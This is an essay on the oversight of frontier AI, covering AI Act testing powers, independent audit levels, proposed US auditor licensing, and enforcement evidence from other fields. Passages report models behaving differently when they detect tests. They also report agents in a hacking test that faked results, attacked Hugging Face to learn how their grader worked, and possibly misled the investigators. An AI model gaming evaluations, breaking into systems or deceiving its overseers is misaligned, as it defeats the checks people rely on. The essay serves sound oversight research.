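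Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European AI Office test a company's AI model when the company's documents are insufficient to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Before making one, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about the company's own tests and safeguards.

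The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the results raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce that risk.

The EU's AI Office can request information from a company first and use evaluators only when the answers fall short. This order is sensible for an agency with few staff, but a company has less reason to answer fully if it knows the office can't carry out a test. The office has the legal power to test models but few people to do it, because its safety unit is small and the scientists on its panel have other work to do for it. The UK has many testers but no such legal power.

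The EU could still use British findings. The scientific panel could presumably cite a published AISI result in a warning, and the AI Office could then ask for access to repeat the test. Repeating the test would take far fewer people than developing it, provided AISI shared the range.

Koonin doubts that governments can make release depend on a safety test, because the risks are too broad, people use the models in too many ways and the technology changes too fast. This is a strong objection to a single pass mark for every model, but a weaker one to Article 92, which lets the AI Office choose a test to fit a particular concern. Breadth is still a problem for any small team, because an agency could spend its first year testing models for hacking ability and learn nothing about biological weapons.

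### How quickly results age

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Earlier, when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. The same version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, about a month after the model's launch. An evaluation result therefore applies to the version tested, because a model's abilities may change while its name stays the same.

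In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models were already ahead of that trend. At that pace, the tasks that models can handle become about twice as long during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. Evaluators therefore have to design tests for models much more capable than those available when they start, and they may still misjudge the difficulty. A law that prescribes a particular test would soon be out of date, so the law should leave the choice of tests to the agency.

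Models also sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. Anthropic warns of this in a 2026 report covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Results like Zero Energy's are less affected, because a model can't fake an ability it doesn't have.

All of this increases the demand for evaluators, who are already scarce. If the EU, the US federal government and California each build a team, they will compete with one another and with developers for the same few people. The 60-day deadline in the American order and the AI Office's slow recruitment suggest that governments tend to create the duty before they have the staff, when it would be safer to hire the staff first.

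### Two studies from October 2026

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that could eventually help a regulator with few evaluators decide which intervention to use first. It contains six AI companies, a body that runs benchmarks (standard tests that give comparable scores), a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In most of the detailed runs, language models make decisions for the companies, funders and regulator. The regulator sees only public scores, incidents and press coverage, and responds with increasingly strong measures. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month after a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later.

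Dave and colleagues tested whether benchmarks work better when their contents are secret, but did not compare the regulator's options. They measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched. Switching from public to secret benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of thirteen benchmarks and widened it on three. For example, the secret version of the clinical benchmark gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, which the companies had worked harder to improve. Scores therefore rose even though the models were no more useful to doctors.

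This result depends on assuming that secret benchmarks measure a slightly different mix of skills from public ones. When the mix was identical, the consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and leave transparency rules and audits for later work. The hypothesis is still relevant to the American order. A classified hacking test is harder for developers to train for, but few outsiders can check whether it measures the right skills.

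The other study, *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), concerns who should do what in an evaluation. A company wants a certificate that its AI system fails in fewer than 5% of real tasks. The company declares which kinds of task the system will face, and an independent body draws the sample and judges the outcomes. An auditor checks 400 tasks and certifies the system if no more than 11 fail. The "budget" in this study is the number of false certificates that a regulator will tolerate, not money or staff. The regulator sets the tolerated error rate for the whole company, which divides it among its products. App stores, cloud providers and insurers can enforce the scheme by refusing to deal with uncertified systems.

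In simulations with invented data, deVadoss found several ways for a company to get around a certification scheme. If the company can describe its future tasks as easier than they are, a system that should fail gets a certificate about 46% of the time. A large enough penalty for inaccurate descriptions cuts this to 0.2%. Auditing tasks sampled from real use, without revealing which ones count, also helps. Suppose a system fails 6% of real tasks but makes 60% fewer errors when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it passes an ordinary audit 74% of the time and an audit with hidden sampling 0.2% of the time.

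Companies can also keep applying for certification. With 24 applications and some systems exactly at the limit, a regulator that applies the same standard each time approves 94% of acceptable systems but has a 23% chance of issuing at least one false certificate. If it halves the tolerated error at each new application, that chance falls to 1%, but it approves only 21% of acceptable systems. A third method approves 92% and keeps the share of false certificates low, but has a 34% chance of issuing at least one. The best choice depends on whether a single false certificate would be catastrophic or a minor problem.

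For a small agency, the most important figure is how much larger an audit must be to give a separate guarantee for a small group of users. Suppose a system works well for 99% of its users but fails the other 1% 15% of the time. An audit of 400 tasks would still certify it 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for that 1% would take an audit of about 31,200 tasks, 78 times as many. A regulator can rarely run audits this large for more than a few groups, so it has to decide early which groups matter most.

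The division of labour in deVadoss's scheme would suit a small regulator even without the mathematics. Developers could publish the pass marks for an agreed set of tests, run the tests and keep the full records. After a developer reported its results, the agency would choose a few of the tests and repeat them, or have private verification bodies repeat them. Two or three evaluators could do that for a handful of companies, as long as the first law gave them a right of access to the models.

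## Audits by independent bodies

An evaluation result applies to one version of one model, but a developer runs many versions and makes decisions about all of them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the July attack came mainly from an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Tests of its public products would have revealed little about that prototype. An outsider has to examine the company to learn which models it uses internally, who approved them and whether anyone read the alerts.

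*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent audits could work. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards, using confidential information as well as public documents.

An accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. An auditor might approve the main public product without seeing a riskier internal version with wider permissions, or the company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still carry it out in small steps inside a larger agent. Safeguards on a public service do little to prevent misuse if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly protected server and run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to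 examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If the records don't account for all the computing a company used, for example, it may have trained a model that it hasn't disclosed.

### From a standard to a consequence

An auditor needs a standard to compare the company with. The easiest one for a legislature to adopt is the company's own safety framework, and Illinois chose it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors will confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Weaknesses in a company's framework therefore weaken the audit. Tarn, the imaginary developer that skipped a promised test, would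 fail, while its competitor with the vaguer promise would probably pass.

The auditor's methods need a standard too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist in accounting but are only beginning to develop for AI audits.

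Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and hires the auditor. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state has no system for licensing auditors.

The auditor then needs access to the models, with and without their safeguards, and to logs, decision records and staff. Companies have good reasons to be careful, since the same auditor may soon work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where outsiders read sensitive files in closed rooms or on monitored computers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

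An auditor with access can compare documents with logs, repeat some of the company's tests and ask employees how they make decisions in practice. The auditor should state how confident it is in its opinion and when the opinion expires, because a new release can make the opinion obsolete within days. In Illinois, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

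An unfavourable audit opinion changes little unless someone acts on it. Illinois can impose penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations of its law. Insurers and large customers could also demand a favourable one before they sign a contract, which would cost the state nothing.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can differ enormously in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an auditor's conclusion.

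| Level and duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
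| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results and broken promises in the areas sampled | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to every model, record and relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
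| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit would not catch Tarn's omission of the second test, but an AAL-2 audit could. The AAL-1 auditor would read Tarn's plan and test results, find that they agree, and report no glaring problem. Tarn's documents don't reveal that it skipped the test, and Brundage and colleagues list gaps between documents and practice among the things that AAL-1 can't detect. An AAL-2 auditor would find the omission in the logs if the sample included that test. A developer could therefore satisfy a law that simply requires "an independent audit" with the cheaper AAL-1 audit, so a legislature should specify the access or the level it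 wants.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in 2027, and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest. They stress that their cost figures are very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or could sell such assessments, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism.

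The cost of an audit looks manageable for the companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest developer that California classes as large about 0.2% of its annual revenue. Finding qualified people is harder, because an AAL-2 team needs specialists in model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes in biology.

### What stays with the regulator

Private auditors can do the work that takes an agency the most time, such as reading logs, repeating tests and interviewing staff, and the companies they audit can pay for it. The agency still has to decide who may audit, check the auditors' work and act on what they find. American accounting works this way. Since 2002, a nonprofit board has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and fined them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

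Two proposals in Congress would create licensed auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026) and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The auditing provisions differ considerably between the draft (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*) and the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

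| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company follow its own framework? | A licensed IVO checks every six months | Any competent third party without financial ties checks once a year |
| Companies covered by that check | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
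| Are the company's safeguards adequate? | The same IVO assesses this for the same companies | A licensed IVO reports at least every six months, but only on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Start of IVO work | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence for an IVO with capacity to take on work |
| Licensing authority | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
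| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The July version suits a small agency better in one respect, because it limits the difficult question of adequacy to the few largest companies. Checking a company against its own framework takes less judgement, so the bill lets unlicensed auditors do it. But the framework and the first compliance audit are both due a year after enactment, so an auditor may have little conduct to compare with the new framework. In Illinois, by contrast, the audit duty begins a year after the law takes effect in January 2027.

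An IVO would have strong rights of access. A developer must give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and may impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe anything it couldn't examine. The auditors who check compliance have weaker rights, because a developer may forbid them to take notes or copy documents.

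The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about each recommendation, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model.

With five very large developers, the Under Secretary would receive at least ten assessments a year, along with the companies' responses. A few experts could read those, but the Under Secretary's office has more work to do before they arrive. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must write rules on safety frameworks, on the licensing of IVOs and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Before granting a licence, the office must find that every element of the applicant's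 plan is adequate, including its tests and methods.

The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the licensing body and its other work, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions neither provision. The bill does let the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of registering them.

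The standard is also hard to apply, because an IVO has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could mean comparing faster medical research with a small chance of mass death, and no accepted method exists for making that comparison. Until the Under Secretary supplies one, two competent IVOs could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

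The penalties are mostly for failing to cooperate. A very large developer can incur them for failing to hire an IVO, withholding records or misrepresenting its response, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendation. The Under Secretary could use the licensing rules to make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, short of a suspension, the main pressure on the company would be publication of the report.

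IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small auditor might stay out of the market, because one mistake could bring a claim for billions of dollars. But with it, the main thing a careless IVO can lose is its licence. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep it by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This defence rewards auditors who look hard for faults, but it also gives them a reason to recommend a long list of changes just in case.

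### Auditors who depend on their clients

The developer would still hire its own IVO, and the Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much such an arrangement can distort an audit. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, as did their later study of inspections.

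Starting in 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The state certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

In practice, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements. In the unchanged system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it, where it attracted little attention. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry then unsuccessfully asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

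The experiment covered 473 plants, and 3ie, one of its funders, puts 233 of them under a new system. The economists changed four things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

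Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

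Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that other industries may respond differently.

The repeat visits would be the easiest part to copy for AI. If five developers were each audited once a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean one extra audit a year. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, and this power could be used for repeat audits without many staff. A second team can rerun a test or trace a sample of log entries, but it would have more trouble checking a judgement about a company's safety culture, which can't be measured the way emissions from a chimney can.

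A central fund and random assignment are harder to arrange, because the regulator would need the power to collect a levy and several auditors would have to be capable of the work. Brundage and colleagues insist on payment from a source other than the developer only from AAL-3 upwards, although they want alternatives explored urgently. The Gujarat result is a reason to begin sooner, since its auditors made short, routine visits, and certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence had not kept them honest. A legislature that adopts audits could put the levy in the first law, before auditors and developers get used to dealing with each other directly.

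### Mandates that outran the capacity behind them

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that play a substantial part in the decision, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does.

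In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations, which is the main weakness of the design.

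The city's consumer protection department relied mostly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the right department.

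A frontier AI law can avoid the problem of scope fairly easily by using a threshold based on computing power, which leaves a company less room to decide that it isn't covered. The department's result is more worrying for a small agency, because the department's officials did look and still missed most of what another team found in the same place. Even a law that leaves the auditing to private firms needs some officials who can tell when an audit is missing or worthless.

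Requiring audits before enough auditors are available can create a backlog, as happened with medical devices in Europe. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a private assessor known as a notified body. A regulation adopted in 2017 tightened the rules and made every notified body apply for a new designation. The designation process took far longer than legislators had planned. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal to extend the deadlines. Many manufacturers had also applied late or with incomplete files.

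Old certificates for medical devices were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. The stricter assessments therefore reached older devices years late, and firms that had prepared on time gained little from doing so.

The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by starting the countdown to the audit deadline only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO that can take on work. But a single licensed firm starts the countdown for every very large developer, even if that firm can handle only one client. If the Under Secretary licenses nobody, the duty to be audited never begins. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they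 can meet demand. A shortage would do less immediate damage than it did with medical devices, because a developer doesn't need an IVO's approval to release a model. It would more likely lead IVOs to rush audits to meet the deadline.

### What OpenAI allowed outsiders to examine

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

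The investigators had unusually good access for a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. To check that the second set was reasonably complete, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

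The investigation changed the account of why the attack happened. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them from small experiments as far as METR could tell. A company's short incident report would probably not include any of these findings.

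METR acknowledges several weaknesses in its work. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that METR didn't notice for some time, and METR can't rule out that the model misled it deliberately. METR also could not run the prototype behind most of the attack, and had to request data from OpenAI's systems instead of searching them directly.

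The investigators had access to more than the agreed scope covered. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions, what they did and why, how they worked together, whether they hid their actions and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

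METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company investigated and fixed the problem properly. It also did not determine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report was good but contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. An audit would cover those failures, so METR's work was closer to an evaluation of the agents' conduct. Its scope also excluded what OpenAI knew in May and whether the company should have stopped the tests then.

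OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the investigators to thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases noted in the text.

While drafting, the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledge that this worry influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. No money had changed hands, so METR was in a much better position than the auditors in Gujarat, but it still depended on the company's goodwill for the next invitation.

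The FRONTIER Act would reduce that dependence. It counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, and after such an incident the Under Secretary could order an IVO to assess a very large developer's monitoring and governance. The IVO could ask about May, but it would need a lot of computing power to read the answers. During the investigation, OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The bill requires a developer to provide records, staff and systems but doesn't mention computing power, which could be added in one line.

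## Evidence on whether requirements strengthen one another

The FRONTIER Act would thus pair reporting with audits, because an incident report could lead to an extra audit. In the earlier example with eight staff, starting with reporting was the agency's best choice only because the invented figures made reporting and audits worth 13 together and 5 apart. A real agency would need some evidence that pairing them adds that much.

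### A test with four groups

The ideal evidence would come from an experiment in which a regulator randomly assigned several hundred similar companies to four groups. The first would have to file safety reports, the second would have to undergo audits, the third would have to do both, and the fourth would face neither requirement. After a few years, the regulator would count the harmful incidents in each group. Suppose it found 20 incidents per hundred companies with neither requirement, 18 with reports alone, 15 with audits alone, and 6 with both. Per hundred companies, reports alone would then have prevented 2 incidents, audits alone 5, and the combination 14. Because 14 is 7 more than the sum of the separate effects, the requirements would be complements.

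The test doesn't work if the regulator leaves out a group. If no companies had audits alone, the regulator would see incidents fall from 18 to 6 when it added audits to reports, but it couldn't tell whether audits would have worked without the reports. If every company had at least one requirement, it couldn't tell what either requirement achieved alone.

A literature search found no AI study with all four groups, though one may exist. The nearest is an analysis of 480 AI incidents by Mumtaz and colleagues. They observed companies after failures and did not compare companies with different sets of duties. They had to count "insufficient evidence" separately from non-compliance, because a missing document can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. They present their proposals for better governance as implications of these gaps and have not tested them.

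There are also few AI audits to compare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. More than 66% of the audits it covers are concepts or proposals. Most have no independent external auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification.

Tax, environmental and workplace safety agencies, by contrast, deal with thousands of similar firms. They can send letters to some of these firms at random and compare those that got a letter with those that didn't, so the most useful evidence comes from those fields.

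### Tax audits and third-party records

A tax authority can catch cheating by auditing the taxpayer or by comparing the tax return with someone else's records, such as an employer's salary records. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied how the two methods interact in Denmark, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

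The audits uncovered almost no evasion on income reported by a third party, but a good deal on income reported only by the taxpayer. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income. For any given item of income, then, audits and third-party records look like substitutes, because auditors find little once the authority has the employer's figure.

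Kleven and colleagues could randomise the audits but not the third-party reporting, and salaries differ from small-business profits in ways besides third-party reporting. Everyone in the sample also lived in a country with an effective tax authority, so the study provides little evidence about third-party records without enforcement.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports two experiments in Chile that come closer to the four-group test. They concern value added tax (VAT), which each firm pays at 19% on its sales minus its purchases. A firm wants receipts for its supplies because it can deduct their cost, and each receipt also records the supplier's sale. Consumers can't deduct anything and have no reason to ask for a receipt, so the paper trail doesn't extend to sales to consumers.

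In the first experiment, the tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Over four months, median VAT payments rose by 7.6% compared with about 306,600 firms that received no letter. A letter about new features of the authority's website had no effect, so the audit threat must have caused the increase. The effect faded over about 15 months.

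Pomeranz then looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The letter made them 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, which leave a paper trail, the increase was 0.12 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The threat of an audit therefore added 1.21 points less where a paper trail existed. The four-group test would measure this difference, and because it is negative, the two methods are substitutes.

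Pomeranz randomized which firms received letters, but not which sales left a paper trail. Comparing two types of sale within the same firm removes differences between firms, but some owners may have read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular. Pomeranz had no direct test for this, though interviews before the mailing gave no sign of it.

The second experiment involved 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose tax returns looked suspicious. The authority told a random half of them that it would audit them in a few months. It later summoned all of them, and its auditors used the firms' books to identify their suppliers and customers. Suppliers of the firms with advance notice became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, compared with suppliers of the other firms. Customers showed no significant change. Both results fit the explanation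 that a firm expecting an audit insists on a receipt for everything it buys, so its suppliers have to declare those sales.

Pomeranz concludes that a paper trail is a substitute for audits at a single firm but a complement to them across a network of firms, because it carries the effect of one firm's audit to other firms. The evidence that it complements audits is weaker. Every firm in the second experiment already had to keep receipts, so no group faced audits without a paper trail. Partly because of an earthquake, the authority audited only 27% of the firms, although those it audited looked similar in both halves of the experiment. Pomeranz also takes the firms' earlier behaviour as a sign that receipts achieve little when nobody checks them, but the authority had picked these firms because it suspected them of evasion.

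Two instruments can be complements at one level of enforcement and substitutes at another. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company obeys a rule when its chance of being caught is above 30%. An audit detects a violation 40% of the time if the company keeps no records and 90% if it keeps them.

| Chance of an audit | Chance of being caught without records | Chance of being caught with records |
|---|---|---|
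| 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 40% | 16% | 36% |
| 80% | 32% | 72% |

If the agency raises the chance of an audit from 10% to 40%, only companies with records begin to obey, so audits and records are complements. If it then raises the chance to 80%, only companies without records improve, because the others already obey, so audits and records become substitutes. An understaffed AI regulator is probably nearer the top of the table, where it gains little from records until it adds some inspections, or from a few inspections unless companies keep records.

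### Companies that moved the false figures

Ecuador's tax authority had good records before it had much power to act on them. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed notices to almost 8,000 companies whose returns showed less revenue than their customers, banks and other third parties had reported. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the companies responded.

Most companies did nothing when they received a notice asking them to correct an old return. Between 11% and 19% corrected it, depending on the year of the return. The authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, and it didn't have the resources for hand delivery.

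In two of the three rounds, the notice included the authority's figure for the company's revenue. In those rounds, companies that corrected their revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of the companies that filed a new return matched the authority's figure exactly. In the round without a figure, companies that corrected their revenue added only 36 cents per dollar. Companies seem to have reported the revenue they thought the authority already knew about.

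They also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. They most often added these costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to check. At these averages, a company with a $100,000 discrepancy would report about $93,000 more revenue and $89,000 more costs, so its taxable profit would rise by less than $4,000. At Ecuador's rates, it would owe about $800 more in tax, compared with nearly $20,000 if its costs had stayed the same.

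The authority's improved checks on one line of the return displaced misreporting to another line, which it could verify only with a full audit. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since 26% of all companies' returns had shown lower costs than third parties reported. But the close match between added revenue and added costs, even for very large corrections, is hard to explain by honest mistakes alone.

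The study compares returns before and after the notices and has no explicit control group. This is less of a problem because companies that received no notice hardly ever corrected an old return. The bigger limitation is that the returns covered years that were already over, so the results only show how companies changed their paperwork. Companies might have behaved differently if they had known about the checks in advance. In a summary of the research, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to help low-income countries collect more tax. They expect it to become more useful as it covers more transactions and as authorities get better at checking the rest.

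### Companies that report themselves

Third-party records are useful because the taxpayer doesn't write them, but most AI disclosure rules rely on what developers report about themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long experience with self-reporting. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, explains that the EPA's Audit Policy can reduce or waive some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves in future.

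*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took companies' voluntary reports of their own violations as a sign of good management and shifted enforcement away from those companies. The companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. At these companies, the reports substituted for inspections. They may also have made the remaining inspections more valuable by freeing inspectors to visit other sites, although the study doesn't measure the gain from those visits.

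An earlier draft by Toffel and Short gives a reason for caution. Facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the improvement was clear only at those with clean records. The draft found neither this improvement nor the lighter scrutiny among facilities with a history of problems.

The main weakness is that companies chose whether to report. A manager who volunteers a violation is probably more careful in other ways, and an observational study can't fully separate the effect of reporting from the character of the people who report. This also limits how far the findings apply to a mandatory system. California requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so publishing one is almost no evidence of how careful a developer is. A report that the law doesn't require, such as an early warning about a near miss, would be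 better evidence.

Regulators should keep monitoring companies that report their own violations. Short told Stanford Social Innovation Review that these companies comply better under certain conditions, and that monitoring them works better than warning them.

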